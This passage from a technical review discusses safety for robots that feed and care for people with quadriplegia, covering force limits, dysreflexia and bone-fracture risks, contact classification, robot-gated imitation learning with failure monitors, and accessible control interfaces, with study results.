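Bones in paralysed limbs also lose mineral, quickly in the first years after the injury and severely around the knee. Clinicians see fractures there after something as slight as a transfer from bed to chair or a twist of the leg. The person may feel nothing, and the first sign may be swelling hours later. Skin-contact limits offer little protection against these fractures, because bones break from bending or twisting, which depends on leverage as well as force. For example, a robot pushing sideways on an ankle with 30 N, well under the 110 N limit for the abdomen, puts a turning load of 12 N·m on a knee 40 cm away (30 N × 0.4 m).

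Autonomic dysreflexia, the sudden rise in blood pressure mentioned earlier, mostly affects people with spinal cord injuries in the neck or upper chest. A full bladder is the most common trigger, but tight clothing, a crease under the thigh or any other painful stimulus below the injury can also start it. The person does not feel the stimulus but may notice a pounding headache, flushing or sweating. Without treatment, blood pressure can climb high enough to cause a stroke. The first response is to sit the person up, loosen anything tight and remove the cause. A robot pressing on a leg may be the cause, and halting it in place does not help because it keeps pressing.

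These risks don't provide a factor by which to divide 65 N, but they change which parts of the body need the most caution. Industrial limits are strictest for the face and among the most generous for the thighs and abdomen. A person with quadriplegia can usually still report that a fork is hurting their face. Their leg bones are weaker and they cannot feel an injury there, so a designer who copies the industrial table will allow some of the highest forces where this user is easiest to injure. A clinician who knows the user's bone density, skin and history of dysreflexia should help set the limits below the neck.

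### Layers of protection

*Keeping the arm away from the body* is the first layer of protection. ADA's motion planner treats the user and wheelchair as one solid obstacle with a margin around it. Virtual walls close off the rest of the space, and a three-dimensional map marks the user's equipment. ADA has separate layouts for eating in a wheelchair and in bed. Nanavati and colleagues also made the planner reject any path on which the joints turn too far, which prevents wide, unexpected swings. However, the planner relies on the body's expected position, so a spasm can throw a leg out of the protected zone. The fork also has to enter the zone to deliver the food.

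*Light and soft hardware* reduces the harm from contact. By the formula above, halving the effective mass of the arm raises the safe speed for a clamped face from 10 to 14 cm/s, or lowers the peak force by about 30% at the same speed. A soft skin spreads and cushions a blow from the arm, but not from the tip of a fork. A related problem is the arm's heavy upper joints swinging near the user's face. *In-Mouth Robotic Bite Transfer with Visual and Haptic Sensing* (Shaikewitz, Wu and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with a small motorised wrist behind the fork, which lets the robot tilt or twirl the fork without swinging those joints.

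Speed limits control the first peak of force. A force threshold, which makes the robot abort a movement when the sensor reading is too high, controls the force after that peak. In the clamped example, the force on the face climbs from zero to 65 N in about 14 milliseconds (a quarter of the spring's natural period). Software that reads the sensor 60 times a second gets a value only every 17 milliseconds, so the force could reach its peak between two readings, even with the threshold set at 1 N. An assessor should ask how often the controller reads the sensor and how long the arm takes to react, then measure the peak force on a dummy.

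Feeding robots use thresholds far below the industrial limits:

| System and phase | Force | Response |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/TS 15066, face | 65 N | Upper limit for design |
| PR2 face-care program, tool at the face | 10 N | Tool retreats |
| ADA, approaching the face | 1 N | Movement aborts |
| ADA, picking up food | 50 N | Robot goes on to the next step |
| ADA, all other movements | 4 N | Movement aborts |
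| Shaikewitz and colleagues, fork in the mouth | 0.3 N | Robot assumes a bite and withdraws |
| Shaikewitz and colleagues, at any time | 3 N | Movement aborts |

ADA's 1 N threshold is about the weight of a small apple. The 50 N threshold is necessary at the plate because a fork has to push hard to pierce a carrot, and nobody should be in its way there. But a user's hand may rest on the table beside the plate, and if the hand is numb, the user might not notice the tines on it. The software must also track which phase it is in, since a robot that still applied the food threshold on its way to the mouth could press with fifty times the intended maximum force.

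ADA's force sensor is in the fork assembly, so it cannot detect the robot's forearm pressing on the user's knee. Low force thresholds at the fork therefore do not protect the parts of the user's body that have no feeling. To protect those, the robot needs torque sensors in its joints, a touch-sensitive skin, or a path that stays well clear of them.

### What a threshold cannot tell apart

The sensor may read 2 N while the fork is in the user's mouth because the user has bitten down, the tongue is pushing the food towards the teeth, the fork has struck a tooth, or a spasm has thrown the head forward. The reading is the same in each case, but the robot should withdraw after a bite and give way to a tongue or a spasm.

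Shaikewitz and colleagues limit the force partly by changing the robot's stiffness during each phase of feeding. Their controller adjusts to the force on the fork 1,000 times a second. While the fork enters the mouth, it yields readily in every direction, so the user can guide it. Once the robot detects a bite, it becomes stiffer along the line out of the mouth so that the teeth don't hold the fork in place, but it still yields sideways. If the robot detects no bite within 1.5 seconds, it withdraws the fork, so the user can refuse the food by doing nothing. Eleven able-bodied people tried the system with eight kinds of food and strongly preferred it to the alternatives. But the robot locates the mouth only once and relies on the user keeping still for the ten-second movement. It also treats a spasm as a bite if the spasm pushes on the fork with more than 0.3 N in the right direction.

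*Feel the Bite*, by Jenamani and colleagues, teaches the robot to tell contacts apart. It distinguishes four:

- **Incidental:** the utensil bumps the mouth from outside because the robot has misjudged its position.
- **In-mouth manipulation:** the user steers the utensil with the tongue, for example towards the side on which they can chew.
- **Impulsive:** a spasm moves the head while the utensil is inside.
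- **Bite:** the user takes the food.

The six volunteers each produced 512 of the 3,072 training contacts, with different utensils and robot settings. They varied each action, for instance by biting with only the teeth or only the lips. The software uses data from the first 100 milliseconds after contact, combining the force readings with the position of the face in the camera images. A *support vector machine*, a standard classification method that works well with small data sets, then classifies the contact as one of the four types.

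The answer selects one of two controllers. The *goal-tracking* controller moves the utensil toward a chosen position, and the robot uses it to bring food in and to withdraw after a bite. The *force-tracking* controller is designed to keep the force on the utensil as low as possible, so the utensil moves along with a tongue or a jerking head. Both controllers yield to some extent, because a head moving at half a metre per second in a spasm covers 5 cm before the 100 milliseconds are up.

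The classifier, trained on five people and tested on the sixth, reached an F1 score of 0.87 using force and camera data together. Force alone gave 0.83 and the cameras alone 0.65, so most of the information comes from force.

### Testing the parts

The cameras still track the mouth. A utensil in front of the lips hides them from a single camera, so the robot carries one camera above the utensil and one below. The tracking software was trained on about 5,000 face images with utensils painted in, to prepare it for a partly hidden mouth. On images of two new people, it placed points on the mouth with an average error of 3.7 mm, compared with 83 and 110 mm for methods from two earlier feeding robots.

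Fifteen people without impairments then compared a robot that tracked the mouth continuously with one that located it only once, at the start. Strapped into a wheelchair, they turned their heads, began to talk, or acted out a spasm as the utensil approached. The tracking robot followed the head, waited while the person spoke, and drew back when the head jerked forward. The other robot kept moving towards the mouth's original position, even when the person was talking or lunging at it. The tracking software updates the mouth's position five to ten times a second, so at 10 cm/s the utensil travels 1 to 2 cm between updates, and the force controller has to handle fast spasms.

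A further 14 people tested the four-way distinction. Coached by an occupational therapist, they played a care recipient who has spasms and can bite only on the right side. One version of the robot recognised all four contacts, another merged spasms and tongue movements, a third recognised only bites, and the last treated every contact as a bite. The two versions that gave way during a spasm felt comfortable, while the version that recognised only bites kept moving towards its target and pressed significantly harder. The version that merged spasms with tongue movements could not store the user's preferred food position, because it could not distinguish a push meant as a request from a spasm. Participants least liked the version that treated every contact as a bite and withdrew each time.

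In this comparison the researchers told the robot which type of contact was happening, so the results show how useful the distinction is when the robot gets it right. When they later ran the classifier on the recordings, it scored 0.72, down from 0.87 in the first test. New people, a looser setting and changes to the robot may all have contributed to the drop. Retraining the classifier on about ten examples of each type of contact from each person raised the score to 0.77.

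A score of 0.72 does not translate directly into missed spasms, but if the robot misread 28% of them, a user who had one spasm per meal with the utensil in the mouth would have about six misread in a week of 21 meals. Mistaking a spasm for a bite is the worse error, because the robot then pulls a fork out of a mouth that may be clenching. If it mistakes a bite for a spasm, it goes limp for a moment and the user waits. The robot should therefore give way when the classifier is unsure.

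### Training on spasms that someone acted

The people who acted out spasms in these tests knew that each jerk was coming and could hold back if the spoon hurt. In one test, the robot announced each jerk by saying "impulse". A real spasm may be stronger, last longer, or also clamp the jaw. Some users also have constant muscle stiffness, which could make the sensor readings from an ordinary bite resemble the start of another kind of contact. The fall from 0.87 to 0.72 occurred between two groups of healthy people, and it could well be larger for people with real spasms.

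Retraining on the user's own data, the obvious remedy, is difficult because users cannot produce spasms on request. A designer could instead record the user's bites and tongue movements, which are easy to ask for, and have the robot treat any contact that resembles neither as a possible spasm. A caregiver could also feed the user ordinary meals using a spoon with a force sensor in the handle, which would capture real spasms without exposing anyone to a robot that is still learning.

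The 13 intended users in the final trial ate cantaloupe from a fork and yogurt from a spoon, at a laboratory, a medical centre or one participant's home. Three have spasms. Others have a small mouth opening, a strong gag or bite reflex, or can chew only on one side. Participants rated the robot safe and comfortable. The parents of a woman with poor control of her jaw said that "when she moved her mouth, it moved with her". Of the four people who could also lean forward for food, some preferred having it placed in the mouth because that took less effort, and one consistently preferred to lean. One participant found the robot a little too fast and another found it too slow.

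This is strong evidence that people with very different impairments are able and willing to eat this way. The evidence on safety is weaker, because the ratings measure how safe people felt over a small number of bites, not how often the classifier recognised a real spasm or how hard the utensil pressed when it missed one. An assessor would want force recordings from every spasm, over many more meals.

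### Washing, dressing and moving a limb

During feeding, contact lasts a second or two and happens where the user can feel it. Washing, dressing and repositioning require the robot to press on skin that may be numb, and the contact lasts minutes. Zanella and colleagues note that current standards contain little on sustained contact, and that collision limits cannot capture its risks.

A washing robot needs a minimum force as well as a maximum, because a cloth that barely touches the skin does not clean it. Pressing with 4 N over 20 cm² gives a gentle 0.2 N/cm². If the cloth slips and a hard corner of its holder presses on 0.1 cm² of skin with the same 4 N, the pressure rises 200-fold to 40 N/cm², but the force sensor's reading stays the same. Rounded, padded tools protect the user from this, which a force threshold cannot do. The robot needs to use its lightest touch on skin over the hips,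 heels and tailbone, and to record how often it has passed over these areas, because repeated rubbing also damages skin.

The main hazard in dressing is a snag, such as a sleeve catching on a bent thumb. If the robot keeps pulling, the thumb or shoulder takes the load. A user who cannot feel the arm may not notice, because the hand is hidden inside the sleeve. The force rises gradually, so it may stay under a fixed threshold for a long time. Comparing the force with the sleeve's progress would detect the snag earlier, since rising force on a sleeve that has stopped moving almost certainly means it has caught. The robot should then slacken the fabric before stopping, because a sleeve left tight around a numb arm could set off dysreflexia.

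Lifting a leg puts the bones at greatest risk. The robot should support the leg on both sides of the knee so that the joint does not carry the weight of the lower leg. It should also limit the bending and twisting loads at the joint, as well as the force at the gripper. If the leg stiffens in a spasm, a controller that pushes harder to stay on its planned path would be pushing against the muscle through a weakened bone. The controller should instead hold the leg's weight until the spasm passes.

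## Having the robot detect trouble and call for help

Force limits protect the user only once the robot is touching them. A robot that detected a problem earlier in the movement could stop or call someone before the fork reached the user. In *robot-gated* supervision, the robot decides when control passes to a human, whereas in HG-DAgger the human decides. Robot-gated supervision could suit a user who cannot take over, because nobody has to watch the robot all the time. However, researchers developed it to save the time of able-bodied supervisors, and their methods still need one of them to respond when the robot calls.

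### Predicting disagreement with the expert

*Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduced SafeDAgger, an early robot-gated method. It adds a second neural network, the *safety policy*, which predicts whether the driving policy's next action will differ too much from the expert's. If so, the expert takes over, and the method adds only the expert's actions from those moments to the training set.

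"Too much" meant a squared steering error above 0.0025, on a steering scale from −1 to 1. Zhang and Cho chose this threshold so that about 20% of the initial training examples counted as unsafe. The threshold therefore determines how much help the car requests, but it isn't based on how often the car would crash.

In a racing simulator, a policy trained only on demonstrations drove perfectly as long as the expert took over whenever a safety policy signalled trouble. The expert had to drive 7.1% of the time on empty roads and 10.8% in traffic, and both figures fell with further training. But the expert was a program that knew the exact position of every car and responded instantly, so the experiment did not measure human effort.

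Zhang and Cho also trained a safety policy to predict disagreement one second ahead, with similar results. With one second of warning, a user who needs 1.8 seconds to stop the arm would still be 0.8 seconds late. The safety policy also works from image features that the driving policy extracts. If those features leave out something important, such as the angle of a fork's tines, the safety policy will probably miss it too.

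SafeDAgger tends to switch back and forth between robot and human. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, point out that every switch takes time, because the supervisor has to drop another task, reach the controls and work out what is happening. They define the supervisor's burden as

burden = L × C + D

where C is the number of switches, L is the time each switch takes and D is the number of actions the human performs. Time is measured in actions. If a supervisor helps ten times for two actions each, there are 20 switches and the burden is 20L + 20. Helping twice for ten actions each costs only 4L + 20. With L = 30, that is 140 instead of 620.

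LazyDAgger makes interventions fewer and longer. Once the human has control, the robot compares its proposed actions with the human's and resumes only when the two agree closely. The threshold for resuming is stricter than the one for calling for help. In three simulated tasks, LazyDAgger switched control between robot and human 60% less often on average than SafeDAgger.

Hoque and colleagues then had a real robot smooth, align and fold a crumpled cloth, with a human on call. LazyDAgger succeeded in eight of ten attempts with 21 switches, and SafeDAgger in two of ten with 53. However, the human made 43 movements under LazyDAgger and 34 under SafeDAgger. Both of LazyDAgger's failures, and three of SafeDAgger's eight, happened because the robot never asked for help even though its planned action was far from the right one.

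LazyDAgger also assumes that the robot can pause the task while it waits for a human. A robot can safely pause with a cloth on a table, but not with a tilted cup at someone's lips. A feeding robot therefore has to move to a safe state before it waits, and it must call for help early enough to get there. During training, LazyDAgger also adds random noise to the human's commands to expose the policy to more varied situations. Designers should do this only in simulation or with a dummy.

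### Adding novelty and risk

Disagreement is a poor measure of danger. A robot arm in free space can stray far from the expert's path without harm, while a small deviation near a face can injure someone. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, replaced it with two scores. *Novelty* measures how much an ensemble of policies disagree about what to do, much like the doubt score in HG-DAgger. *Risk* covers places that the robot knows well but where it still tends to fail, and one of their examples is moving an eating utensil close to a person's mouth. They define it as

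risk = 1 − Q

where Q is a learned estimate of the probability that the robot will complete the task from its current state, with later success counting for slightly less. The robot calls for help when either score exceeds its threshold.

The supervisor sets a budget, the share of time steps at which the robot may ask for help. With a budget of 1%, the thresholds are set so that 1% of the states the robot has already visited would exceed each one. Hoque and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg:

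| Method | Success alone | Success with a human on call |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 24 of 100 | Not tested |
| SafeDAgger | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 |
| HG-DAgger | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

When help was available, the human performed about a fifth of the actions in ThriftyDAgger's successful runs. A user who cannot perform those actions would have to rely on the robot alone, which succeeds 73% of the time.

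When someone is able to take over, a robot that calls for help can let them do other work in the meantime. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game, which stood in for work such as cooking. The robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with LazyDAgger. They also completed 5.1 with HG-DAgger, but for that method participants watched the robots continuously instead of playing the game. A caregiver in the kitchen might benefit in the same way, though participants in the study could reach the controls without leaving their screen.

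The budget for calls is a problem for a user who depends on help. Hoque and colleagues suggest that it could be lower at night, when fewer operators are available. Cutting it from 1% to 0.1% would stop the robot from calling in nine out of ten situations that previously exceeded a threshold. The fork would be just as dangerous at night, but the robot would report fewer problems. When fewer people are available, limiting what the robot attempts, for example to feeding with a soft spoon, is safer than changing the thresholds.

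A second problem is that risk here means failing to finish the task. If success is defined as "food delivered", a fork that scrapes the lip on its way in still succeeds. A designer could also require the contact force to stay below a limit throughout, so that the score reflects harm as well.

### Learning when a human would step in

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, criticise novelty scores for missing some dangers and triggering unnecessary calls for help. In one of their driving examples, the car in front turned suddenly and the human judged that the policy needed help, but the novelty score stayed below its threshold. In another, the score triggered a call on a curve the policy could already handle.

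Cai and colleagues' Adaptive Intervention Mechanism learns to predict when the human would intervene. It trains a score towards −1 for the human's actions and towards +1 for policy actions that clearly differ from them. A further training step spreads high scores back to earlier moments, so the robot can call for help before it makes a mistake. As the policy improves, fewer of its actions differ from the human's, and the robot calls less often. In a driving simulator and simple grid worlds, they report a 40% improvement over ThriftyDAgger in the amount of human takeover and in learning efficiency.

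The method begins with several runs in which a human watches and takes over, so it still needs a capable supervisor, but only at the start of training. The robot also learns when to call for help from that supervisor's timing, so one trained by a fast expert may call too late for a slower user.

### AutoIntervene

Many recent policies predict a whole series of movements at once, called an *action chunk*. If the robot misses its grip on a piece of food, it may carry on smoothly towards the mouth with an empty fork. AutoIntervene, which Tang and Zhi (2026), in *AutoIntervene*, developed for a two-armed robot, checks each chunk against a memory of the runs on which the policy trained. Each memory entry pairs the camera images from one moment with the movements that followed. The check works as follows:

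1. The software finds the 16 memory entries that look most like the current scene. It compares all three camera views and counts only the worst match, so that two good views cannot hide a problem in the third.
2. For each arm, it picks the three of these entries whose movements are closest to the planned ones, and works with the arm that matches worst.
3. The *visual support* score is how closely those three entries resemble the current scene.
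4. The *action risk* score is how far the planned movements differ from theirs, averaged over the last five checks.
5. If visual support is too low or action risk too high in two checks in a row, control passes to the operator.

Each time the policy takes control, the software picks the 16 stored runs that best match the scene. It then searches only a short stretch of each and moves that stretch forward as the task progresses. Without this limit, it might match a fork leaving the mouth with one approaching it. While the operator is in control, the software searches the whole memory, because the operator may have moved on to a different part of the task.

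Tang and Zhi set the thresholds by running the same check on six successful demonstrations kept out of training. A plan passes if it does better on each score than the worst 5% of those demonstrations' results. To regain control, the policy must do better than the worst 30%, which prevents it from resuming when it is only just out of trouble.

In seven tasks, such as folding towels and packing boxes, the initial policies succeeded in an average of 30.9% of unassisted runs. After two rounds of training on the operator's corrections, they succeeded in 80.0%, compared with 68.6% when the operator decided when to take over and hand back. The operator was in control for an average of 123 seconds per task, compared with 180 with manual switching. Recording ten more full demonstrations took about 466 seconds and raised success to only 56.0%. These times exclude time spent waiting for a call.

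AutoIntervene passes control to a pair of leader arms like those in I3L, so the operator still needs working arms. A user with quadriplegia would receive the robot's call for help but could not operate the leader arms.

### How reliably the monitors call

Tang and Zhi also tested the robot's calls for help while it opened a box lid. In ten runs they moved the box 5 cm so that the grasp failed, and in ten more they changed nothing. For comparison, they adapted two older monitors, one from LazyDAgger and one from RND-DAgger. The RND-DAgger monitor reacts to unfamiliar scenes.

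| Monitor | Failures caught | Correct calls among all calls, box moved | Undisturbed runs with a false call |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoIntervene | 100% | 100% | 0 of 10 |
| LazyDAgger | 40% | 100% | 8 of 10 |
| RND-DAgger | 80% | 16% | 9 of 10 |
| AutoIntervene without visual support | 0% | No calls | 0 of 10 |
| AutoIntervene without action risk | 90% | 100% | 0 of 10 |

The older monitors may have done badly partly because they were designed for other policies. AutoIntervene's perfect score also comes from a small test. A monitor that missed a quarter of failures would still catch ten in a row about 6% of the time.

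A call for help counted as correct if it came up to three seconds after the failed grasp. That is soon enough to rescue a box lid, but a fork moving at 10 cm/s travels 30 cm in that time. Two consecutive checks at five checks a second alone take 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, during which the fork travels 2 to 4 cm, and averaging the action risk can add to the delay.

In another test, the researchers lowered an object so that the grasp failed while the scene looked almost unchanged. AutoIntervene caught every failure, but only because the robot kept trying until the software reached the end of its stored runs. Without that part of the software, it caught 30%. A fork 2 cm too high might also look nearly right on camera, and a feeding robot cannot safely keep trying until the monitor detects the failure. Neither score measures force, so the monitor could miss an elbow pressing on the user's thigh.

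AutoIntervene worked with three types of policy, but each policy had learned only one task. *VoiceGuard* and similar systems use vision-language-action policies, which build on large general models and may fail in different ways. Tang and Zhi recalculate the thresholds after every round of training, so even a monitor that works well needs recalibrating when the policy changes. They also describe Sentinel, which checks whether successive plans are consistent and whether the task is progressing, and Rewind-IL, which returns the robot to a state already verified as safe. Returning to a safe state suits this user better than a handover because nobody has to take the controls. For any monitor, an assessor should ask what share of failures it misses with the policy the robot will use to feed the user, and how many false calls it makes at the same threshold.

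### Choosing a threshold when nobody can catch the misses

Successful demonstrations are enough to set AutoIntervene's thresholds, but they can only be used to measure how often the robot would reject a good movement. Measuring how often it would miss a failure requires examples of failures, which someone has to recognise and label. In a laboratory, the supervisor usually does this. Nobody should provoke failures near a user's face, so the examples have to come from tests with a dummy, volunteers who act them out, or near misses during real meals.

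Suppose a detector gives each bite a danger score, and the robot calls for help when the score is above a threshold. Scores for ordinary bites follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for bites that are going wrong follow the same curve, but with a mean of 3. In this example, one bite in 1,000 goes wrong, and a meal has 30 bites.

| Threshold | False calls per meal | Dangerous bites missed | Missed in 10,000 bites |
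|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.2 | 31% | 3.1 |
| 2.0 | 0.7 | 16% | 1.6 |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 6.7% | 0.7 |
| 1.0 | 4.8 | 2.3% | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 9.2 | 0.6% | 0.06 |

At three meals a day, 10,000 bites take about 16 weeks. With the threshold at 2.0, the detector misses 1.6 dangerous bites in that time. An able-bodied diner who dodges nine out of ten of those would be exposed to 0.16, while a user who can neither dodge nor stop the robot in time is exposed to all 1.6. Giving this user the same protection with the detector alone would require lowering the threshold to about 0.85, which would raise false calls from 0.7 to 5.9 per meal.

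Few caregivers would tolerate six false calls at every meal, so the robot could first back the fork away and look again, then call someone only if the second attempt also exceeded the threshold. If each retreat took ten seconds, six of them would add a minute to the meal. If false alarms on the two attempts were independent, about 1.2 false calls per meal would remain. The real number would probably be higher, because a reflection or an unusual plate could cause both false alarms.

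In this scheme, crossing the sensitive threshold triggers an action the robot can take by itself, and the robot calls the caregiver only if the problem persists. This works only if the detector reacts before contact and the robot's path back is clear.

### The monitor on a feeding robot

The PR2 robot in *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* had a monitor that combined readings from cameras, a microphone, the joints, the motors, a touch-sensitive skin and a force sensor at the utensil. When the readings differed too much from those of a normal run, the robot stopped and moved its arm back to where the current step had begun, keeping the spoon level. The software also estimated which of 12 common causes was the most likely.

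In *Towards Assistive Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2016) collected examples of failure for an earlier version of the detector by asking five able-bodied people to push the arm, make loud noises or refuse to open their mouths. The detector first modelled how the sensor readings change over a normal run, then used the labelled examples to separate normal runs from abnormal ones. It outperformed the group's earlier detectors, and its sensitivity was adjustable. But some of the intended users could not push the arm, and the examples listed in the paper do not include a spasm or a choking fit.

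After each run, participants also marked it on the screen as a success or a failure, and the researchers used these labels to train and test the monitor. Users with quadriplegia could do this too, since it takes one click and there is no hurry. But they cannot mark a problem they did not notice, such as pressure on numb skin.

During development, the first author, who is able-bodied, used the robot to eat on 22 days. Of 444 feeding attempts, 16 failed (3.6%), or about one per 30-bite meal. The causes included a camera fault, utensil collisions, a system freeze and false alarms from the monitor, which caused some bites to fail that might otherwise have succeeded. A newcomer would probably have more problems than an expert user who knows how the robot behaves.

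In February 2017, before those 22 days, Henry Evans used the robot at his home for three days to see whether he could manage without help from experimenters or caregivers. He ran more than 130 feeding attempts in morning, evening and night-time light. The paper counts 70 attempts as free of anomalies. Some of the others were probably disturbed on purpose, because the visit also tested the monitor. He ate successfully and rated the system safe and easy to use, though an experimenter with a run-stop was there throughout.

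For the later study with eight people with motor impairments, the researchers made the monitor less sensitive to avoid false alarms. They explain that anomaly detection was not the focus and that an experimenter was always ready to press the stop button. The robot succeeded in 99 of 100 attempts, and the one failure came from an accidental press of the on-screen stop button. This is good evidence that the robot can feed people, but the study relied partly on the experimenter to catch problems. A home user with the same settings would have the less sensitive monitor without an experimenter ready to stop the robot.

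The paper also describes the risk of *aspiration*, when food enters the airway. Evans has difficulty chewing and swallowing, so the researchers sat him upright and gave him yogurt to reduce this risk. A better motion monitor would not remove it, because stopping or retracting the arm would not help a user breathe if they cannot clear their own airway. The researchers suggest that a robot may need an emergency alarm to alert nearby caregivers in such cases.

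The PR2's monitor ran only while the robot was picking up and delivering food, but a person may start to choke several seconds after the spoon has left their mouth. An airway alarm would need to keep monitoring the user between bites and for some time after the last one. It could not rely on the sound of coughing, because someone whose airway is completely blocked makes almost no noise.

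## Letting the user supervise and correct the robot without taking over

Several studies support much of the argument that a user's inability to intervene depends on the interface, and that designers should build a better one instead of looking for another supervisor. A user with quadriplegia may be unable to answer AutoIntervene's requests for help because they cannot move its leader arms. The same person may drive a wheelchair with their chin, write emails with a head tracker, and know better than anyone else in the room how the fork should approach.

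### What users can do with a suitable interface

Grice and Kemp (2018), in *In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates*, tested a web page for controlling a PR2 with any device that can move a cursor and click. The page shows the view from the robot's head camera with the controls drawn over it. To move a gripper, the user clicks a ring around it, and the gripper moves one step of 1.5 to 25 cm in the direction of the click. A yellow outline shows where the gripper would end up, so the user can spot a mistake before clicking.

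Fifteen people new to the system controlled a robot in Atlanta from around the United States, many from home. They used seven kinds of input device, including head trackers, an eye tracker, voice control and a stylus held in the mouth. On the Action Research Arm Test, a clinical test of reaching and grasping scored out of 57, their median score with their own arms was 3. After an average of 72 minutes of practice with the robot, their median score using it was 17. Grice and Kemp expected a maximum of 22, because the robot has only two fingers and cannot pick up some of the test objects. Twelve of the 15 then drove the robot to a shelf, fetched a water bottle and brought its straw to the mouth of a mannequin. Of the 23 people who met the entry criteria, only one dropped out because they could not complete the training.

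Henry Evans also used this robot at home for seven days in 2016. He performed 59 tasks in about 22.5 hours with a head tracker and one mouse button. Feeding himself yogurt was slow, at about one bite every five minutes. His most successful use, which the researchers had not planned, was having the robot hold out a hairbrush for scratching his head and a towel for wiping his mouth. He once stayed comfortable in bed this way for about 2.5 hours without asking anyone for help.

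In *Independence in the Home*, Padmanabha, Yang and colleagues (2023) gave Evans a motion sensor to wear on his head, because a screen can get in the way of tasks around the face. He controlled a Stretch, a light mobile robot with one arm, by tilting his head up or down and turning it left or right. The further he moved his head, the faster the robot went, and movements of less than 10 degrees did nothing. He used a mouse button to switch between modes for driving, moving the arm and using the gripper, and an idle mode in which he could look around without moving the robot.

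Over seven days, Evans completed all 17 set tasks, 13 of them without a researcher resetting the robot or the objects. Every day he used the robot to move a blanket off his upper body, wipe his face with a tissue and throw the tissue away. The time this took fell by 47%, from about 16.5 minutes to just under 9. He needed no resets in the set tasks after the third day, though he knocked over a cup in a separate comparison on the fifth.

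In the study by Yang and colleagues, a man with a complete C5 injury used muscle signals from his forearms to control a mobile robot arm, which he had never done before. He completed 11 tasks, each taking between about 2 and 12.5 minutes. His time for fetching a drink fell by about 33 seconds a day over the second week. The software reads his muscle signals every 40 milliseconds and issues a command only if at least six of the last 11 readings agree. Together with some smoothing, this rule reduced false commands from 4.2% to 0.1% for his left hand.

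*Beyond Cybathlon* (Scheidemann, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2026) describes an operator who controlled two four-legged robots with arms, using a games controller that he moved with his lips and activated by sucking and blowing. At Cybathlon 2024, a competition for assistive technology, he completed nine of ten household tasks within the time limit. The robots walked between tasks by themselves, because the team had found that steering them there took about a quarter of the operator's time.

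### Correcting in minutes and rescuing in a second

In terms of the earlier checklist for training methods, these studies show that many people without hand function can produce the right motion with a suitable interface, but not that they can act in time.

In most of this teleoperation, the robot moves only while the user is giving a command, or it finishes a short step and waits, so a slow user usually loses only time. Grice and Kemp's participants took an average of four and a half minutes for each completed test item, which an able-bodied person finishes in about five seconds. Those who completed the drinking task without help took an average of 29 minutes, which was possible because the water bottle stayed in place. With a policy in control, the arm keeps moving while the user decides what to do, even when it is bringing a fork towards the user's mouth.

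Grice and Kemp also measured how quickly the participants could point at targets on a screen. The average was 2.36 bits per second, with a range from 0.71 to 4.58. In this measure, the difficulty of reaching a button in bits is

log₂(distance / width + 1)

A stop button seven button-widths from the cursor has a difficulty of log₂(8) = 3 bits. At the average rate of 2.36 bits per second, reaching it would take 3 / 2.36 = 1.3 seconds, and the slowest participant would need 4.2 seconds. A fork moving at 10 cm/s would travel 13 cm in the average case and 42 cm in the slowest, in addition to the distance it covered before the user noticed the problem.

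A muscle gesture is quicker. Yang and colleagues' software needs roughly 0.24 to 0.44 seconds to register one, during which the fork travels 2.4 to 4.4 cm. But the user must first notice the problem, and the robot must be in the right mode, because a gesture that lifts the robot's arm in one mode may turn its wrist in another.

Interfaces that react quickly also react to accidental movements. Evans's head-controlled robot sometimes moved when he had a spasm, or when he looked around the room without switching to idle. The sensor's readings also drifted, most noticeably when involuntary shaking in his legs made his head shake too. He could detect the drift only when the robot moved unexpectedly. Padmanabha and colleagues suggest software that recognises involuntary head movements by their speed, since deliberate commands are slower, and puts the robot into idle mode. This is a sensible default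 for a feeding robot too, because a frightened user may also jerk their head.

Other people also stayed close by during the studies. Two researchers lived in Evans's home in 2016 and watched every session, and a researcher stayed near Yang and colleagues' user to stop the robot if necessary. Mistakes can hurt a user even when the user controls the robot. Evans, for example, irritated his skin while shaving hard-to-reach places.

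A better interface can still include a faster stop. In Scheidemann and colleagues' home trial, a button under the operator's chin cancelled everything the robot was doing and disconnected his controls until he pressed it again, so he could stop the robot without first working out a correcting movement. In the competition, he had used the same button to switch between the two robots, which shows how easily another command can take up the control best suited to stopping.

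The objection therefore holds for decisions that can wait, such as which bite to take, whether the arm is in a good position or how to recover from a failed pickup. The user can supervise these decisions with the right interface. For the last few centimetres before the mouth, the robot still needs to move slowly, yield on contact and have a separate stop.

### Six meals on campus

*Variable autonomy* lets the user choose, moment by moment, how much the robot does by itself. Nanavati and colleagues list its value among the three main lessons from their studies of ADA, the feeding arm with the watchdog and low force thresholds. ADA normally moves by itself, but the user can pause it and, in the full system, steer it with on-screen buttons.

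The first study tested part of this system with five participants and the researcher with a C2 injury who helped develop it. Each ate a meal of their choice in an office, a conference room or a cafeteria. One member of the team ate with them, another took notes and a third watched the software, ready to shut it down. The users could pause, go back and retry, but could not steer the arm.

Nanavati and colleagues counted off-nominals, the departures from the plan, and recorded whether the user or a researcher dealt with them:

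| User | Condition | Operates phone or tablet by | Meal, minutes | Resolved by user | Researcher interventions | Usability grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | C3 injury | Voice | 53 | 8 | 1 | D |
| P2 | C5 injury | Stylus | 55 | 2 | 10 | C |
| P3 | Arthrogryposis (stiff joints from birth) | Stylus | 54 | 7 | 7 | F |
| P4 | C3 injury | Touch | 57 | 22 | 3 | A+ |
| P5 | C5–6 injury | Touch | 51 | 5 | 1 | B+ |
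| Researcher | C2 injury | Mouth joystick | 29 | 3 | 2 | A |
| Total | | | 298 | 47 | 24 | |

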